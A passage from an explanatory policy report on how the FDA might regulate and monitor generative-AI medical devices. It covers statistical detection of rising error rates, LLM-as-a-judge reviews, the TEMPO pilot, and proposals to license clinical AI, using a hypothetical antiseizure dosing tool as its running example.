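Pooling works this well only if the tool gets worse at every hospital. If it gets worse at only one of the ten, the pooled error rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.2%. By the same formula, detecting that change takes about 31,000 reviews, or three years.

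| Where the error rate doubles | Time to detect it from one affected hospital's own reviews | Time to detect it from the pooled reviews of ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| At all ten hospitals | 20 weeks | 2 weeks |
| At one hospital | 20 weeks | 3 years |

Reviews pooled across hospitals should quickly reveal the effects of a supplier's update, but a broken data connection or a misleading lesson is easier to find in one hospital's own results. The manufacturer can use the same reviews for both analyses, but if it tests ten hospitals separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. It therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second sample before it acts.

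Paragon Health Institute proposes shared registries in which hospitals with the same device compare summary results without exchanging patient records. The registries would also collect errors that harmed nobody and alert the FDA, the manufacturer and other hospitals. They could detect both general and local problems if hospitals agreed on what counts as a serious error. However, participation would be voluntary, and a hospital without staff to review outputs would have little to contribute.

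Reviewers can also focus on patients for whom they expect more errors. Suppose the whole increase comes from excessive doses for patients with poor kidney function, who make up 5% of patients. The error rate in this group would then rise from 2% to 42%, and in 20 reviews of these patients, clinicians would expect to find about eight errors instead of fewer than one. This check would be far quicker than a random sample, but reviewers have to guess the right group in advance. The hospital still needs some random reviews to find problems that nobody anticipated.

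### Re-benchmarking and automated judges

The manufacturer can use the test results from before authorisation as a baseline for re-benchmarking. Reusing the same cases saves money, and hospitals don't have to share patient data. Paragon suggests testing frequently at first, then less often if a device proves stable. Innolitics proposed nightly tests to the FDA in 2024, with synthetic cases made to resemble each hospital's patients.

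Re-benchmarking is good at detecting a supplier's update, but it can't detect a change in the patients or in a hospital's record system, because the test cases stay the same. At hospital C, the tool could pass the test every night while live patients' kidney results failed to reach it. The company also has to test each hospital's version, with its own prompt and memory, since a test of the standard product would miss a bad lesson the tool had learned at hospital A. The marked answers need updating whenever guidelines change, or the tool will lose marks for giving current advice.

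The FDA might let companies use language models as automated judges to score benchmark answers. These judges could also make it much cheaper to review live outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of such judges and found that the judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts. But only eight of the studies evaluated treatment advice and five dealt with clinical safety and quality, so there is little evidence that such judges can reliably review a tool that recommends drugs.

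*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the LLM judges' agreement with experts was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the experts, so a low score doesn't always mean that the judge is wrong. In one large evaluation, a panel of models scored 0.47 on a measure of agreement with clinicians, while the clinicians scored 0.43 with one another.

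Judges have known biases. They may prefer the first of two answers, a longer answer, fluent but weak reasoning, or text from a related model. Testers can swap the order of answers, hide which model wrote them, control their length and combine several judges. Yet 36 of the 49 studies did not test for any bias, and none checked whether a judge's standards changed over time. This is a serious gap for monitoring because a supplier can update the judge as well as the tool, and a stricter judge could make the tool's performance appear to fall.

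A judge can also agree with experts on most recommendations while missing every serious error. If 2% of recommendations contain a serious error, a judge that approves everything agrees with an accurate expert 98% of the time. A hospital should ask what share of serious errors the judge catches.

The table compares three ways to detect the same rise from 2% to 4% at a hospital with 200 recommendations a week. It assumes that a judge catches 80% of serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable recommendations, and that the clinicians' verdicts are correct.

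| Method | Clinicians' reviews each week | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians review a random sample | 20 | 20 weeks |
| A judge grades everything, and staff watch the share it flags | None | 9 weeks |
| A judge grades everything, and clinicians check what it flags | 13 to 16 | 2.5 weeks |

The combination is about eight times as fast as random review and takes less of the clinicians' time, but clinicians never see an error that the judge shares with the tool. Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that ordinary measures of agreement can't distinguish accurate grading from these shared errors. A hospital that uses a judge should therefore also have clinicians review a small random sample of the outputs that the judge approved.

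### Monitoring shared capabilities instead of separate tasks

A large hospital may use language models for dozens of tasks, and reviewing 20 outputs a week for each would soon overwhelm its staff. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose organising these reviews around capabilities that several tasks share, such as summarising, extracting facts, translating or supporting decisions.

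One argument is that how a model learns affects how its performance changes after deployment. A conventional sepsis predictor learns one task from a particular group of patients, so its developers should expect it to get worse as patients change. A general language model has not learned a clinical task from a defined population, so nobody can assume the same steady decline. It may still behave differently across populations, but in ways that are hard to predict. Since many tasks draw on the same abilities, a weakness in one task may appear in others.

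Kellogg and colleagues give the example of an imaginary hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When staff combine the reports from all three tasks, they find that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. Shortening the input fixes the problem in all three. An automated judge would screen most outputs, and people would examine those it flagged.

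The example is plausible but hypothetical, and the paper doesn't test the method at a real hospital. The method's benefit depends on errors having a common cause. Suppose the three tasks each have a serious error rate of 2% and staff review 20 outputs a week from each. If a fault in the model doubles all three rates, staff can detect it in under seven weeks by combining the reviews, instead of 20 weeks by tracking each task separately. If only the rate for discharge instructions doubles, the combined rate rises from 2% to 2.7%, which takes about 50 weeks to detect. Combining data across hospitals likewise speeds up the detection of shared faults but makes a fault at one hospital harder to detect.

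The premise about populations also needs qualification. It fits the Ugandan results for single drugs, where the language model transferred between cohorts much better than the statistical models. But a tool with learned memory does learn from a defined group of patients, so the older expectation that its performance will worsen as patients and practice change is still reasonable.

Sorting errors by capability can be difficult too. When the antiseizure tool recommends too much levetiracetam, it may have failed to extract the kidney result, miscalculated the dose, or never received the result. Only the first two are failures of the model's abilities. If staff file all three under "decision support", they may blame the model for a broken data connection.

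The approach fits hospitals better than manufacturers. The maker of the antiseizure tool can't see the discharge instructions that another company's product writes, and its legal duties concern its own device. A large hospital can compare products that use the same model, but a rural hospital with one such tool has no others to compare it with. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor shared models together, which would require them to record their use of the models in a standard form. They accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need human oversight and separate monitoring of each task. The antiseizure tool's dosing advice would be a strong candidate for both.

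They also point out that once a decline is detected, someone must be responsible for finding the cause and restoring performance. They recommend trying a better prompt or an updated document store before changing the model. For a regulated device, however, even such a repair may be a significant change that needs authorisation. The hospital may then have to switch the tool off while it waits, which is harder if staff are no longer used to working without it. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks unaided. At hospital C, this would mean physicians sometimes choosing an antiseizure drug before looking at the tool's advice.

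## Should regulators accept less evidence before sale in return for monitoring?

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about the benefits and risks of a generative AI device "through greater reliance on postmarket monitoring". If it did, the antiseizure tool's maker might sell the tool after a smaller study and collect the remaining evidence from patients in ordinary care. The agency hasn't proposed how much smaller the study could be.

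Lenz points out that FDA guidance on premarket approval and De Novo requests already allows data collected after sale to settle some open questions about effectiveness. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to use this option. If the agency uses it for generative AI, she expects it might also use it for other devices.

### The case for the trade

One argument starts from the fact that no company can test a tool on every case. Eglovitch quotes the FDA's concern that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a billion ways, and the antiseizure tool reads free text, which can vary even more.

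A tester doesn't need every possible case to estimate a tool's error rate. A random sample of 3,000 patients gives the same precision whether there are a million possible cases or a billion. But a sample can easily miss rare failures that will eventually occur when the tool is widely used. This is a good reason to monitor the tool, but it doesn't justify a smaller study before sale.

A better argument is that evidence gathered before sale goes out of date. Innolitics describes a premarket study as a snapshot of one model version and one test population, both fixed months before launch. The supplier may have replaced the antiseizure tool's model by the time hospital C installs it. Monitoring could also cover every hospital that uses the tool, whereas a three-hospital study can easily miss a problem like scanned kidney results.

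Cost is another argument for accepting less evidence before sale. A company pays for a premarket study before it has any revenue, and Innolitics warns that the expense can bankrupt it. Patients then lose a useful tool, and no safety database records that loss. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome because it works for device companies, and it has argued since 2024 for accepting monitoring in place of some premarket evidence, but the problem is real for small firms.

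### How many patients are exposed before anyone notices

Suppose that the antiseizure tool makes a dangerous recommendation in 0.5% of cases, and that the FDA would refuse it if a study found even one. A study of 3,000 cases would almost certainly find one. With 300 cases, the chance of finding none is

0.995<sup>300</sup> = 22%,

so the smaller study would let this tool through about one time in five.

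Now suppose ten hospitals buy the tool, each uses it at 200 visits a week, and clinicians review a random tenth of its advice. The reviewers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous recommendation within three weeks. By then, the tool would have made about 6,000 recommendations, about 30 of them dangerous. Doctors would probably have caught some of those 30.

If only one hospital used the tool, reaching the same 95% chance would take 30 weeks, but the number of dangerous recommendations would again be about 30. That number depends on the share of advice that clinicians review. If they reviewed half of it instead of a tenth, the expected number would fall to about six. A regulator that accepted the trade could therefore limit the harm by requiring intensive review in the first weeks.

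The example favours monitoring because it assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous recommendation and that the company acts on the first one. Some harm also takes longer to appear. Valproate, an antiseizure drug, can cause birth defects, so wrongly recommending it for a young woman might harm a child she conceives years later. A reviewer could catch that error at once by reading the recommendation, but monitoring based on patient outcomes would detect it only after the harm had occurred.

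The same ten hospitals could instead run a silent trial. At 200 reviews a week, they would reach 3,000 cases in 15 weeks without exposing any patient to the tool's advice. Accepting less evidence about accuracy before sale would therefore make the tool available about 15 weeks sooner. If the tool is good, waiting for the trial would deprive patients of its benefits, particularly at hospital C. The case for collecting evidence after sale is stronger for effects that a silent trial can't measure, such as whether patients have fewer seizures when their doctors see the advice.

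### Who would do the monitoring?

The discussion paper assigns the monitoring to manufacturers, who depend on hospitals for much of the data. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring because current standards are too loose. She said academic centres like hers scrutinise AI tools closely. She thinks vendors should ensure that their products keep working, but said "that's not always happening".

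Hospital C has no such staff. Checking 20 recommendations a week, at 15 minutes each, would take five hours of an outside neurologist's time. Under the trade, its patients could get a tool that had less testing before sale, without the checks meant to make up for it. The FDA could avoid this by requiring the manufacturer to pay for reviewers at every hospital, but the manufacturer would then save less money.

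### What the FDA could compel

The FDA has left open whether its existing powers cover the ideas in its paper. It has limited power to order surveillance of a device already on sale, so the special controls in a De Novo decision would probably be its best way to require monitoring of the antiseizure tool.

Removing a tool quickly is harder. The FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device, and to tell clinicians to stop using it, if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. Advice that is slightly worse than a doctor's own judgement might harm many people without meeting that test. Cancelling a clearance can also take a long time. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA should have used the public process for reclassifying a device when it cancelled the clearance of a knee implant.

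The agency has enforced monitoring conditions before, but slowly. In October 2015 it ordered the three makers of duodenoscopes, flexible instruments for examining the bile ducts, to study contamination after the devices spread infections. In March 2018 it sent all three warning letters for not meeting the requirements. In January 2012 it ordered safety studies of surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, a condition in which organs press into the vagina. In April 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling the mesh for transvaginal repair, after concluding they hadn't shown that its benefits outweighed its risks.

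Software is easier to withdraw than these products. A company that hosts the antiseizure tool can switch it off everywhere in minutes, whereas surgeons can't easily take mesh out of patients. Deciding that the tool must stop takes longer. The FDA could speed up that decision by agreeing on stopping rules with the company before sale, such as suspending the tool if reviewers find two dangerous recommendations in 1,000.

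### The TEMPO pilot

A limited version of this trade is already in operation. FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) announced the pilot in December 2025. TEMPO is linked to ACCESS, a payment model in Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. Under ACCESS, which began in July 2026, Medicare makes recurring payments for managing a chronic condition and ties them to measurable results. Medicare can expel organisations that miss its standards, and it will publish participants' results after adjusting for patients' risk.

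The FDA generally expects devices in ACCESS to have its authorisation, but a manufacturer in TEMPO can ask for enforcement discretion, under which the agency chooses not to enforce certain rules. These can include the requirement for authorisation before sale, the rules for investigational devices, and the federal rules on informed consent and ethics review. The agency agrees the details with each manufacturer, for example that the labelling must include appropriate cautions. The discretion applies only within the payment model. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company that offers the same device elsewhere needs the usual authorisation.

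Before a device is used under TEMPO, the FDA still asks for data showing that the device is adequately safe, works as designed and could reasonably be expected to help patients. It also excludes devices with a potential for serious risk. The agency postpones proof of effectiveness, and acknowledges in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it hasn't yet evaluated effectiveness for these uses.

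In return, participants collect data on how the device performs in patient care and share them with the FDA. The agency suggests that applicants propose performance goals, a statistical plan, a date for seeking authorisation, and interim reports on adverse events and new risks, for example every six months. The data may not be enough for authorisation.

The FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Four manufacturers had joined by August 21, 2026, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

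| Company | Product | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, using glucose readings and AI analysis |
| Cadence | HypertensionOS | Carries out routine steps in starting and adjusting blood pressure drugs, under a clinician |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Gives cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent, with a clinician overseeing |
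| SonderMind | Smartphone app | Helps adults with depression or anxiety, alongside therapy or medication |

Becker's Behavioral Health reports that Cadence and Limbic both use generative AI, and MedTech Dive also gives Limbic as an example of a generative device in the pilot. The evidence is weaker for Cadence, because MedTech Dive describes its product, HypertensionOS, only as AI-assisted software that works within predefined eligibility criteria and safety checks. If a fixed rule sets the doses, HypertensionOS may be more like the insulin app UpDoc than the antiseizure tool.

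Cadence's existing results also show a weakness in data from ordinary care. In a retrospective analysis of more than 23,000 people, average blood pressure fell by 7/5 mm Hg over 30 weeks, but MedTech Dive's coverage mentions no comparison group. People often enter such a programme after an unusually high reading, and their next readings tend to be lower whatever the treatment. The FDA's list of useful information for TEMPO doesn't mention a comparison group either. Without one, the agency may learn that patients improved but not how much the device contributed.

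Because Medicare pays for results, the payment model gives companies a strong reason to measure them. It may also encourage companies to enrol patients who are likely to improve anyway. Adjusting for risk reduces this problem only if the records capture the differences between patients.

Enforcement may be easier in TEMPO than for an authorised device. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* explains that the FDA can narrow or withdraw its discretion if safety concerns arise or the company misses its milestones. The ordinary rules would then apply again, and the FDA would have no clearance to cancel. The agency also limits the pilot to US entities that keep their device records at a registered American facility, partly so that it can inspect them. But ArentFox Schiff notes that the FDA didn't define in advance the evidence thresholds or how long its discretion would last, so outsiders may struggle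 to judge whether the agency applied its conditions strictly.

The pilot may also seem unfair to companies outside it. A company that paid for a full study could reasonably object if a competitor's device reached patients without one.

Even if TEMPO succeeds, it will provide little evidence about the antiseizure tool. TEMPO doesn't cover epilepsy, and the tool's potential for serious harm would probably rule it out. Blood pressure is easy to measure often, whereas seizures are irregular and patients may not report them. A good result for HypertensionOS would support accepting less evidence before sale in return for monitoring for low-risk tools with quick, measurable outcomes, but the FDA would need separate evidence for riskier ones.

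### Where interested groups stand

The comment period for the discussion paper closed on October 19, 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants both the evidence required before sale and the controls after it to increase with risk. It also asked the FDA for examples of when a silent trial would produce evidence reliable enough to support an application. Silent trials could reduce the cost of gathering premarket evidence without first testing the tool's advice on patients.

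ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth companies, asked for manufacturer accountability, advance change plans, and joint federal and state sandboxes (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). A sandbox lets companies try products under supervision while a regulator relaxes some of its rules, much as TEMPO does. The AMA, a doctors' association, supports risk-based oversight that protects patients while allowing responsible innovation. That position could allow less evidence before sale in return for monitoring when a tool is low-risk, but it gives little support for doing so when a tool recommends antiseizure drugs.

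Patient advocates have concentrated on products outside the FDA's rules. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the same outlet that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Concern about these products can support accepting less evidence before sale in return for monitoring. If authorisation cost less, some of the companies that make them might accept regulation, and their patients would gain monitoring they don't have now. That would depend on whether the monitoring was also cheap enough to attract the companies.

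### Licensing clinical AI like a clinician

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a more structured way to stage the evidence in JAMA in April 2026. Their framework is for AI that acts with little or no supervision, and Bergman explained it in an interview with Penn LDI:

1. The system scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialist examinations.
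2. It works under supervision in a clinic, where clinicians review its cases until it has performed adequately with a set number of patients.
3. It receives a licence for defined tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe alone.
4. The licence expires after a year or two unless the system qualifies for renewal, and monitoring continues throughout.

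Under one proposal, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department, funded by developers' fees, and its certification would bind the states. Eric Bressman, who made a similar argument in 2025, is open to placing the work inside the FDA instead. He warns that federal inaction is producing a patchwork of state policies. Utah, for instance, already allows AI to prescribe some drugs.

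The expiry date is an advantage over the trade the FDA describes, because a licence would lapse unless the developer showed that the system still worked, whereas the FDA has to build a case before it removes a device. The supervised period would also test the system in the clinic that uses it, so it could reveal missing kidney results before the system ran without supervision.

How much supervision this would require depends on what counts as a setting. If every clinic is a separate setting, a developer with 30 customers needs 30 supervised periods. If one licence covers all rural clinics, the developer can expand with little extra supervision, but most of those clinics will have had no local test. Supervision may also be hardest to arrange where the proposal could help most. Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians, so clinicians elsewhere would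 have to review its cases.

The examination would be a weak filter, because passing it is weaker evidence of broad competence for a model than for a doctor who has spent years with patients. It also wouldn't show whether a hospital's prompt or document store had made the finished product worse.

A model that gets levetiracetam dosing wrong can repeat the error at every licensed clinic on the same day, whereas a doctor who misunderstands the dosing endangers their own patients. A supplier can also replace the model overnight, so a one-year licence might cover several versions that were never examined. The new office would need rules for model changes, similar to those the FDA is still working out.

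A doctor who practises badly can lose their livelihood, but software can't be punished, so any penalty has to fall on a company or an institution. Bergman says the institution that deploys the system would carry "real responsibility" under the proposal. Groups representing doctors and hospitals have been lobbying the FDA to put that responsibility on the developers.
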